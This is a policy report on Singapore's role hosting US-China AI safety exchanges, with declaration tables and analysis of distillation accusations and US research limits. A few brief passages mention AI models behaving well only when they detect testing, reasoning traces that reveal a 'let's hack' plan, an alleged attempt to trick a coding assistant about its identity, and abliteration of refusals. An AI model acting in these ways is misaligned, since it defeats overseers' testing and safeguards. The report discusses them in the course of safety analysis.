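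Chinese officials have grounds for suspicion as well. Eleven of the 20 countries on the original list belong to NATO, and Australia is also a US treaty ally. Chinese officials could see the Call as a Western project with a few non-Western members, while American officials could see it as the global governance that Kratsios rejected. No official American or Chinese response to Singapore's proposals is publicly known.

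Balakrishnan has sometimes spoken like a campaigner. In October he said that neither powerful states nor big companies should monopolise the rules governing technology (Chee, 2026, *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*). He compared today's technology companies to the British and Dutch East India Companies, which had armies and governed territory, although he named no firm and said he hoped they were not the same. An executive from a technology company might not see him as a neutral chair.

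Singapore's defenders can reply that a convener may have views on process without favouring any party's position. A chair can insist, for example, that everyone gets a hearing and that someone keeps a record. Singapore chaired a UN working group on cybersecurity from 2021 to 2025, and Balakrishnan cites the group as proof that states can still agree on norms in a divided world. The United States, China and Russia all took part, and the group adopted its final report by consensus. Singapore had its own interests in cybersecurity throughout, but they did not disqualify it from the chair.

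This reply works better for some of Singapore's proposals than for others. The incident pilot is almost entirely about process, since it would only collect and pass on what participants choose to report. A framework convention starts with process but is meant to make later obligations possible. Mandatory testing and capability thresholds are matters of substance, because they could delay or stop a product. Wong has taken a position on both, and developers who disagree with him are aware of it.

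The companies may object to common rules less than their governments do. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for binding rules in September, though from the US Congress and not from an international body. CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency* (2026) reports that Shanmugam said the companies had shown "an attitude of cooperation" when governments asked for faster warnings. In November, some of the largest AI companies joined governments in pledging to test their most powerful models and share warnings of serious incidents (Teige, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, 2026). Teo Chee Hean, the chairman of Singapore's state investment company Temasek, has argued in a speech for this kind of arrangement, in which small countries work with companies and non-profits as well as with other states (CNA, *Small countries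 need more cooperation with companies, NGOs in fractured world*, 2026).

Nobody yet knows whether campaigning has harmed Singapore's position as a host. Both scientific exchanges took place before the Call, so their guest lists are not evidence either way. A third exchange would be the first real test, particularly if American companies sent fewer people or Chinese public bodies stayed away.

### Singapore as ASEAN chair in 2027

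Singapore will have another platform in 2027, when it chairs the 11-member Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Wong received the gavel in Manila on 17 November and announced the theme "Deeper Integration, Wider Partnerships", according to AsiaOne's *Deeper integration, wider partnerships as Singapore takes ASEAN helm in 2027* (2026). The chair hosts the summits and has a large say in the agenda, but ASEAN decides by consensus, so Singapore can't commit other members to a position they don't share.

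The plans Singapore has announced so far for its ASEAN chairmanship are mainly economic. CNA's *Singapore to push for single ASEAN market, closer energy and digital links* (2026) lists a single market first. On AI, Baharudin's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption* (2026) describes plans for shared AI tools and easier movement of data between countries. Goh's *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (2026) adds that Singapore will try to align the region's approaches to AI governance. Norway, by contrast, plans to make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in the same year, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

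Singapore can build on some existing safety work in ASEAN. It chairs ASEAN's working group on AI governance, which produced a voluntary guide for companies and later extended it to generative AI. Teo said in February that members were exploring practical testing tools and hoped to develop safety benchmarks that reflect the region's concerns. Malaysia set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network while it chaired ASEAN in 2025. ASEAN has no agency able to enforce standards, and Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned in New Delhi that standards have no effect without one.

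A common ASEAN position on the two powers' AI projects looks even harder to reach. In September ASEAN had no position on either China's proposed AI organisation or the American-led AI coalition, and Singapore was still considering an invitation to join the Chinese organisation, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Devaraj (2026), in *S’pore to deepen integration, widen external ties as ASEAN chair in 2027*, reports that Balakrishnan wants ASEAN to look beyond its traditional partners. As chair, Singapore will also host the East Asia Summit, a yearly leaders' meeting that includes both the United States and China. Singapore could put incident reporting on the agenda without asking either government to sign the Call.

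## The case that small-state convening changes little

Singapore can host scientists, test applications and campaign at the United Nations without changing how anyone builds or releases a frontier model. Some critics think it has too little influence over those decisions. Others object that contact with Chinese researchers is itself dangerous, or that documents that are easy to agree on take the place of tougher measures.

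### Who makes the decisions

Realists in international relations argue that states act mainly according to their power and interests. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1994 that international institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. On this view, a meeting in Singapore succeeds when Washington and Beijing already want it to, and any agreement the scientists reach there reflects the two powers' interests.

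The spending gap supports the realists. In a September 2026 analysis of middle powers, Brookings put the expected capital spending of five American technology companies that year at more than $700 billion, which no coalition of middle powers could match. Singapore founded the centre that became its safety institute with S$50 million, less than a ten-thousandth of that amount. In his Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman called smaller nations already "dangerously dependent" and expected American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse.

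Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, expects the countries that own frontier AI to pull further ahead while the others remain customers. He wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models, at a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years, according to Reed. In *What AI Summits Are For*, he expects useful international AI policy to produce trade deals and industrial plans instead of "treaties and papers". If he is right, a small country's ministers could spend their time on something more useful than a research agenda.

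Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank in Singapore, has doubts too. In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), he called steering safely between China and the United States perhaps the most daunting of Singapore's AI challenges. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes him on an American proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents. "In terms of actually dialling back competition, little will change," he said, because companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage. He was not talking about Singapore's exchanges, but if an arrangement between the two governments would do so little to reduce competition, a text by scientists would presumably do even less.

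Singapore's leaders share much of this outlook. "History is replete with the carcasses of small states," Balakrishnan told an audience in Aspen, Colorado (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript, 2025). According to the Belfer Center study, Singapore's relevance to the world is "not at all self-evident," and its leaders know they must offer the great powers something of clear value.

The guest lists also support the realists' case, since the leading American companies sent only a few people in 2026 and the US federal government sent none.

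Supporters can accept all of this, because they claim only that presidents and chief executives act on beliefs about the risks and about their rivals, and that scientists supply some of those beliefs. A government that cares only about its own interests still has to find out what they are. For instance, if its country's AI models behave well only when they detect that they are being tested, it needs to know that, no matter who discovers it. The realist argument is therefore strongest where the two powers' interests conflict, and weaker where each would take precautions if it expected the other to do the same.

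Some scholars think countries in Singapore's position have more room to act than realists think. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) uses case studies of South Korea, Singapore and India to argue that "swing states" can influence AI governance by delaying and hedging, aligning selectively, and helping rival systems of rules converge. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) makes a similar argument about small states that shape AI governance and find a place in the industry's supply chains. But a plausible route to influence wouldn't satisfy the realists, who would want a case in which a frontier developer or one of the two governments changed course. Singapore's exchanges haven't yet produced one.

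Supporters can also argue that even a small effect may justify the cost. Suppose an exchange costs $3 million and has a one in a thousand chance of preventing an accident that would cost $10 billion. The expected benefit is $10 million, so the exchange is worth holding. If the chance is one in a million, the expected benefit is only $10,000. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, so the low cost of a meeting justifies trying it and looking for results, but not assuming that it works.

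### The copying accusations of September 2026

The security argument starts from the opposite assumption, that contact between scientists has effects, some of them bad. An American researcher might accidentally reveal how to train a better model, and a Chinese company might gain respectability by appearing in a safety document beside its competitors.

Distrust deepened on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing six Chinese firms of copying American models' abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many prompts. The firms were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accepted that distillation can be legitimate, but said the six firms had broken American companies' terms of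 use, extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. They also used a grey market of resellers ("transfer stations") to get around geographic limits and hide their identities. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies considered distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the value of the copied data.

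The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period. The error weakens confidence in the details more than in the general accusation, which covers several firms and a longer time.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day as groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Its spokesperson called distillation a common practice that American firms also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. This response mostly defends distillation in general and does not address the alleged use of resellers to evade restrictions. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, also objected to "unfounded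 accusations" but had not read the agencies' reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). Both ministries said China still wanted to cooperate on AI.

Alibaba, one of the six firms, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus four months before the accusation. Critics can say that Singapore gave Alibaba a place beside Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it allegedly copied. Supporters can reply that contributors took part as individuals and that the Consensus does not certify anyone's conduct. Americans can also download Alibaba's open-weight models, so they have an interest in how carefully its engineers test them.

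The alleged copying took place through commercial accounts, not scientific meetings. Cancelling the exchange would not have stopped it, because a company that needs millions of answers from a model can't collect them at a two-day meeting on Sentosa. A meeting could still leak ideas, which may take only a sentence to pass on.

In a 2023 study, Guest and colleagues considered the danger that safety dialogues could leak insights about AI capabilities. Safety and capability research overlap, so an expert may struggle to discuss one without touching on the other. A leak could speed up the most advanced developers, leaving less time for precautions, or help more groups build dangerous systems. The study judged the added risk to be small, because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference, and those who think it should stay secret will probably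 keep quiet at a safety meeting too, especially with people from a rival country in the room. Guest and colleagues acknowledged an exception for researchers who are willing to discuss unpublished work. Organisers can reduce the risk by forbidding technical specifics, choosing guests who will respect that rule, and leaving out people who work directly on making models more powerful.

That last precaution has a drawback, because these people also know the most about the newest systems. The choice of topic usually has less of one. Tan Kiat How suggested evaluation, incident reporting and, as Lee reported, communication as common ground. Two countries can agree on whom to call after an accident without discussing how anyone trains a model.

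The accusations have nevertheless made some safety topics more sensitive. Safety researchers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers because it can reveal a bad plan, as in the "let's hack" case. The American agencies list extracting this reasoning among the copiers' advanced tactics. Scientists can still compare methods for detecting deception in a model's reasoning, but American companies now have more reason to withhold the transcripts from them.

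The agencies' remedies could also affect testers in Singapore. The agencies advised American companies to look for unusually heavy use and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying. A safety institute that sends thousands of prompts through an ordinary account might look as if it is copying the model. If the developer altered the answers, the institute would not be testing the model that other customers use. Singapore's institute therefore needs formal agreements with developers more than it did before.

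### American limits on research contact

Two months before the accusations, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American computer science, had announced a ban of its own. In a letter of 8 July, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, NSF told researchers that it would no longer fund work with organisations on US restricted lists or with their employees. The leading researchers on an NSF project would also be barred from holding posts at those organisations or taking research funding from them. NSF had previously tried to manage the risks of such work but now considered that insufficient. It planned to introduce the ban in the fiscal year beginning in October 2026.

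The lists contain hundreds of Chinese universities, laboratories and other bodies, according to a *Science* report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists in *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. Congressional Republicans believe that any interaction with China threatens national security, according to the same report. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called NSF's decision commendable and sensible and urged other agencies to follow it, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. Guancha also quoted Peter Michelson, a Stanford physicist who thought the ban would only harm American science.

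Guancha reported that Tsinghua University, which supplied eight of the fifteen Chinese contributors to the 2025 Consensus, was not on the lists. The White House budget office has proposed a broader rule that would bar federally funded scientists from working with any Chinese institution, including Tsinghua. *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (Global Times, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that the proposal had drawn nearly half a million comments. The Post analysed 50,000 of them and found about 88 per cent negative. A stopgap funding law delayed the rule from October to December. It was still a proposal on 7 December, when *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) reported scientists' warnings about it.

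The effect on Singapore depends largely on what NSF counts as collaboration. The agency's letter does not define the term, and Guancha reported that researchers were asking whether it covered a conference talk or a shared byline. An American professor could probably comment on a Singapore draft as long as no NSF grant paid for the work. But Steptoe, an American law firm, warned that institutions that falsely certify their compliance may face investigations and penalties, so a cautious university might tell its staff not to take part. Singapore could pay for the travel and the meeting, which would keep American federal money out of the exchange, but it could not protect a professor's future grants.

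Critics can see these limits as proof that Singapore is working against American policy. The limits also make a third-country meeting more useful to the scientists who can still attend, since they have fewer other chances to meet.

### A text that everyone can accept

People who worry about AI risk may support contact with China and still find the Singapore Consensus disappointing, because it leaves out the pace of AI development, thresholds and enforcement. Jaan Tallinn has argued for a slowdown. In September, Lim and Kok reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for one, although he believed that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. The Consensus does not address whether to slow down, which both men considered an urgent question, though neither was attacking the document.

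The need for near-unanimity explains much of this. If ten groups can each block a proposal, and each has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a call for more research on incidents, the chance that all ten accept it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance of accepting a limit on releases, the chance that all ten accept it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real groups influence one another. But such a process removes contentious proposals, however important they are, and the measures that would burden developers most are likely to be dropped first.

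The critics are more worried that the text could do harm. A minister who wants to avoid legislation can point to a successful conference, and a company can mention its attendance when asked what it is doing about safety. Talk of danger can also backfire. Guest and colleagues describe repeated experiences of people hearing about catastrophic risks and coming away more eager for their own side to have such powerful systems.

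Published criticism of the Consensus itself is harder to find than these general complaints. TechTrends KE's *Singapore AI Safety Blueprint Seeks to Bridge Global Divides in AI Governance* warned that the 2025 text faced "a number of hurdles", but no detailed critique by a safety researcher has turned up, though one may well exist. The lack of criticism could also be because likely critics contributed to the text or did not think it important enough to criticize. Harjani's 2025 remark that Singapore had "assiduously avoided" the debate about superintelligence comes close, but it was about the government, and the scientists' text of that year did cover the subject.

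Some evidence counts against the charge that the text replaces stronger demands. Several leading scientists have taken part in both the Singapore exchanges and the private dialogues, whose participants made firmer demands in Shanghai three months after the first exchange. Tallinn's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, supported the second exchange, and Prime Minister Wong signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models four months later. These people, at least, still wanted more than a modest research agenda. It is harder to tell whether the agenda satisfied governments and companies that were less interested in stronger measures to begin with.

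People in Singapore are also still discussing the pace of AI development. In September 2026, Miro Plueckebaum, the founder of the Singapore AI Safety Hub, argued in The Business Times that pacing it is possible and asked how Singapore could contribute. His view of pacing is more hopeful than Balakrishnan's.

### What would change each side's mind

A realist should reconsider if a frontier developer, or the American or Chinese government, changed a safety test, a budget or a release decision and the people involved traced the change to Singapore. This evidence would be more convincing if the change happened while US-Chinese relations were bad, because good relations could otherwise explain both the meeting and the change. Supporters of convening should lose confidence if attendance just rises and falls with those relations, or if Washington and Beijing settle the same questions directly without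 using the work done in Singapore.

On security, the most reassuring result would be if American and Chinese institutes ran a joint test that improved both sides' safety work, and a later review found nothing in it that would help a rival build a stronger model. Strong reasons for concern would include a documented leak from a scientific meeting, or an accused company using its place on the contributor list to deflect questions about its conduct.

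Critics who want firmer limits should think better of the exchanges if the next Consensus proposes a specific threshold, or if participating companies accept a safety rule that costs them money. Supporters should worry if a government cites the Consensus as a reason not to legislate, or if a third edition again calls for thresholds after models have passed the levels its contributors feared.

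## Which international AI declarations Singapore has backed

Since 2023, governments have produced more than a dozen joint texts on AI, most with a public list of supporters. Singapore has backed nearly all of them. The lists help test its claim to work with both the US and China, because they show which texts it backed when the two disagreed.

In the tables below, "yes" means a government signed or endorsed a text, and "no" means only that it is missing from the published list. The government may have refused, not been invited, or needed more time. Only the UN votes show whether a government opposed a text or abstained.

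### Civilian texts

| Text | Date | Host or sponsor | Singapore | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | United States | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Yes | Yes | No |
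| UN resolution on building AI capacity | July 2024 | China | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2024 | Council of Europe | No | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | France | Yes | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | India | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Norway and Finland | Yes | No | No |
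| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | France | No | No | No |

Agreement peaked early, with the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which lists 28 countries and the European Union. They accepted that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by accident or on purpose, and resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. Singapore's two scientific exchanges match that aim well.

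In 2024 the United States and China also supported each other's resolutions at the UN General Assembly. The American resolution was about safe AI for sustainable development, and the Chinese one was about helping countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, which a government joins by not objecting, so the adoptions are weak evidence of any government's preferences.

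The first split came at the Seoul summit that May. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit's texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, and Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country among them. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement the next day. China is on neither list, although its officials took part in the ministers' safety discussions in person, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Beijing might have found the leaders' pledge to "protect and promote democratic values" awkward, but that can't fully explain China's absence from both lists, because the ministers' text has no such phrase.

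The only treaty in the table is the convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states. It commits the states that join it to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States helped negotiate it and signed it on the day it opened for signature. Singapore took no part in the negotiations. Countries outside Europe that did not negotiate the treaty can join only by invitation after it takes effect, so Singapore's "no" in the table does not reflect a choice between the United States and China.

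The positions reversed in February 2025, when China signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) and the United States did not. Singapore also signed. Most of the statement concerns access to AI, jobs, energy use and open markets, with one short paragraph on safety. Davies reported that some experts called the text "devoid of any meaning". A year later, India hosted talks in New Delhi where the United States and China once again endorsed a common declaration. Fortune (2026) described it as a non-binding agreement on broad principles that 88 countries and international organisations adopted.

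Singapore was the only one of the three countries to sign the Call for Control. The day after its publication, Wong wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026).

### Military texts

| Text | Date | Host or sponsor | Singapore | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action | February 2023 | Netherlands and South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
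| Political Declaration on military AI | 2023 | United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2023 | Austria | For | For | Abstained |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | South Korea | Yes | Yes | No |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2024 | Austria | For | For | For |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2025 | Austria | For | Against | Abstained |

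REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Its first text was a general appeal for responsible use, which both the US and China endorsed. The 2024 Blueprint went further and called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, among other things. China attended that summit but didn't endorse the Blueprint. Singapore endorsed it, co-hosted the summit, and had held the consultation for Asian governments earlier that year.

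The American declaration sets out non-binding practices for armed forces, such as testing AI weapons thoroughly, keeping senior officials responsible for the riskiest uses, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not.

Austria's resolutions concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The first asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and later ones added consultations in New York and called for progress towards an agreement. The three resolutions received 152, 166 and 164 votes in favour. The United States voted for the first two and against the third.

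The United States and China both declined to endorse the text of the most recent REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026, so the summit is not evidence that Singapore stands between them.

### Counting sides

The United States and China took different positions on eight of the 16 texts. Singapore took the American position on five (both Seoul texts, the American declaration on military AI, the first autonomous weapons vote and the REAIM Blueprint) and the Chinese position on the Paris statement of February 2025. It agreed with neither country on the 2025 autonomous weapons vote, and it could not sign the eighth text, the Council of Europe convention.

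| | With the United States | With China | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian texts | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Military texts | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Singapore agreed with the United States on five of the seven texts, with China on one and with neither on one. A state that supported every text, regardless of who else did, would have the same record. The apparent American tilt, which is stronger on military matters than on civilian ones, therefore reflects the fact that China supported fewer of the texts than the United States did. Most of the sponsors were also American allies, who were more likely to write something Washington could accept.

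Singapore supported 14 of the 16 texts, and one of the other two was not open to it. It has not opposed or abstained in any of the recorded votes in the tables. This consistent participation suits a small country that wants rules to exist and prefers to help write them.

The cases in which the United States or China changed position are more informative than the total. The United States backed every text in the tables in 2023 and 2024, but in February 2025 it refused to sign the Paris statement, which Singapore signed. In December 2025 it opposed a resolution it had supported twice, while Singapore voted for the resolution a third time. If Singapore had been following Washington, its positions should have changed in 2025. Singapore also did not follow China's changes in position when China signed at Bletchley, stayed off both Seoul lists, and then signed in Paris.

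The military result is less certain because it rests on few texts. Singapore leans toward the United States in one sense, since it endorsed an American set of practices for armed forces and helped run a summit whose outcome China rejected. A Chinese officer could reasonably connect both with the American use of Singapore's bases. The three votes on autonomous weapons are weaker evidence, because Singapore voted with more than 150 other states each time.

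### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

France published the Paris Declaration, also called the "Paris Call", on 9 November 2026. It is the only text in the tables that Singapore apparently could have joined but didn't.

In the declaration, governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or weapons. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to build a public repository, which could hold testing tools and red-teaming methods. If they do, a laboratory in one country could compare its results with another's without first working out how each ran its tests.

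The second part divides responsibility between developers and governments. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having a way to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. They acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which means editing an open-weight model so that it no longer tends to refuse harmful requests. Governments recognise a need for laws that settle who is accountable after large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

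The third part covers warnings. The signatories want to classify incidents the same way, share timely information about serious ones, and explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments also commit to offering secure channels for whistleblowers, so that employees with reasonable grounds can report a systemic risk without fear of losing their jobs.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. The wording supports the complaint. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could do without changing anything. They must be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The declaration contains no deadlines,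 penalties or capability thresholds. Unlike the Call for Control, however, it has the signatures of companies that build the models.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six government signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The texts also differ slightly, since the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the most urgent tasks and the Canadian version does not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed. The Dutch list does not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. In Seoul two years earlier, the 16 companies that made safety commitments had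 included a Chinese one, although the Chinese government was not on the ministers' list.

According to Canada's version, the text remains open to new endorsements. There are no known reports of Singapore joining by early December, and no known public explanation for its absence.

One possible reason is that Singapore objected to the content. The declaration includes legal accountability for cross-border damage and protection for whistleblowers, which involve domestic law, and Singapore prefers to start with voluntary guidance. Yet much of the rest resembles what Singapore wants. The third part is almost the same as Wong's proposal, twelve days earlier, for an incident-reporting pilot. The declaration also includes a role for the International Network, the group of national AI safety institutes to which Singapore belongs.

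A desire to avoid offending the US and China doesn't explain much either, since Wong signed the Call for Control although neither country had.

A comparison with the Call suggests a more ordinary reason for Singapore's absence. Only five of the 20 countries on the original list published by the President of the Republic of Finland appear on the Dutch list for Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The 15 missing countries include Singapore, Germany, Spain and Australia. Governments with such different laws are unlikely to have shared one objection. Some may not have attended or may have wanted longer to study the text. Singapore's absence would be more significant if most of the others joined over the following months and Singapore did not.

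### How much a signature costs

Most of these declarations commit governments to so little that signing one is weak evidence of a government's intentions. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, for example, ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without proper safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit nine months later. Singapore and the United States both agreed to this. The Paris statement of February 2025 does not mention thresholds, and no government faced visible consequences for letting the plan lapse.

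The leaders' text from Seoul had more effect. Its annex set out an ambition to build an international network on the science of AI safety, which became the International Network later that year. Singapore, but not China, was a founding member. Signing a declaration can therefore matter when it leads to membership in a group that keeps meeting.

The risk of signing also depends on how many others sign. Singapore took little risk when it voted with 163 other states against Washington's wishes in December 2025. The Paris statement of February 2025 also carried little risk, since more than 50 countries supported it. A government stands out more in a group of ten or twenty, where a great power that objects can easily notice each signatory.

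Singapore looks closer to the United States if we count only declarations backed by small groups of countries. It was one of ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration. In December 2025 it also joined the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI and its supply chains. MDDI (2025) was careful to call that declaration non-binding. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists Singapore among the ten countries that signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration a week after the Paris Declaration. The San Francisco text aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology. China did not sign it, and because American agencies have accused Chinese firms of copying models, Chinese officials could easily see their country as the target.

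The tables leave out these two supply-chain texts because they are not about AI safety in the sense of keeping systems under control. Including them would change the count from 5–1 to 7–1. Neither count includes a small Chinese-led group. CNA reported in September that Singapore was still considering joining China's proposed AI organisation. Joining would be more significant than signing alongside China in Paris, where dozens of American allies also signed.

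Attendance at the two scientific exchanges is a rough test of whether Singapore's endorsements discourage the people it wants to host. By April 2025 Singapore had endorsed the American military declaration and the REAIM Blueprint, both without China. Researchers from Chinese institutions still contributed to the first Consensus, and more contributed to the second. Singapore had signed the Paris statement over American objections two months before the first exchange, and American frontier developers still sent people. American federal bodies stayed away from both exchanges, even though the two governments had agreed in New Delhi before the second. Singapore's signatures do not seem to have kept either side's researchers away. The effect of the Call for Control and the San Francisco Declaration on attendance is still unknown because both came after the second exchange.

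### Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates

Two other small states that deal with both the US and China have similar records. The table covers the same civilian texts and adds the first vote on autonomous weapons.

| Text | Singapore | Switzerland | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both UN resolutions on civilian AI, 2024 | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
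| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | No | No | No |
| UN vote on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | For | Abstained |

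India's Ministry of External Affairs lists Singapore and Switzerland among the supporters of the New Delhi Declaration, and The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) also lists the UAE. Switzerland, a member of the Council of Europe, joined its convention in 2025. Neither Switzerland nor the UAE was among the small group of countries whose leaders backed the Seoul Declaration.

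Switzerland is legally neutral but has backed nearly as many of these declarations as Singapore has, because none of them obliges anyone to take part in a war. The main difference on frontier AI is the Call for Control, which Singapore has backed and Switzerland has not. On that text, Singapore has taken a more exposed position than Switzerland, even though Singapore says it isn't neutral.

The UAE's record on civilian texts is even closer to Singapore's, since it too signed the Call and was missing from the Paris Declaration. The day after that declaration, it joined a separate French text on protecting children from untested AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026), so its absence was hardly a snub to France. This also somewhat supports the ordinary explanation for Singapore's absence.

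In the first five rows on which the powers disagreed, counting only texts each state had a chance to support, Singapore and Switzerland each sided with the United States three times and with China once. The UAE sided with the United States once and with China twice, so by this count it is the closest of the three to Beijing. Yet the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration alongside the United States, and Switzerland did not. The count is therefore a poor guide to whom a government will work with when technology and money are involved.

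A list of signatories is no better as a guide to which country will make a good host. Switzerland and Singapore had both signed the Bletchley Declaration before American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and neither country's signatures set it apart. Officials choosing a city also care about things the list doesn't show, such as whether the host can keep a secret, whether both delegations can get visas, and whether they have worked with the host's diplomats before.

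## How closely Singapore is tied to each side

Singapore has ties with both the United States and China that would be damaging to break. These ties are better evidence of where it stands than the declarations it signs, which usually require little of a government.

### Bases and training

American forces have used Singapore's air and naval bases under a 1990 agreement, which the two governments renewed in 2019 to run until 2035. American aircraft carriers can dock at Changi Naval Base. Singapore has little airspace of its own, so it trains fighter pilots in the United States, and it has ordered 20 American F-35 fighters. Buyers of such aircraft depend on the seller for spare parts and software for decades.

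Singapore's relationship with the United States stops short of an alliance, since neither country has promised to defend the other. Singapore also has a defence agreement with China, which the two upgraded in 2019, and they hold joint exercises that are much smaller than Singapore's exercises with the United States.

Beijing has objected more to Singapore's military training in Taiwan, which began in 1975. In November 2016 Hong Kong customs officers seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise there and kept them for about two months. The training had not stopped Xi Jinping from choosing Singapore a year earlier for a meeting with Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, the first between leaders of the two sides since 1949.

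### Chips, cloud services and models

Singapore's AI systems run largely on American hardware. Its research supercomputer uses Nvidia chips, and in 2024 Amazon promised to spend another S$12 billion on cloud services there by 2028. *How Singapore can become the ‘Switzerland of chips’* (Sergi and Chen, 2026) proposes the country as a neutral place for chips, capital, talent and data, and cites official figures that it produces about 10 per cent of world semiconductor output and 20 per cent of chipmaking equipment. But many of the plants belong to American companies such as Micron, which have to follow American export rules abroad too, so Singapore's chip industry is less neutral than the comparison with Switzerland suggests.

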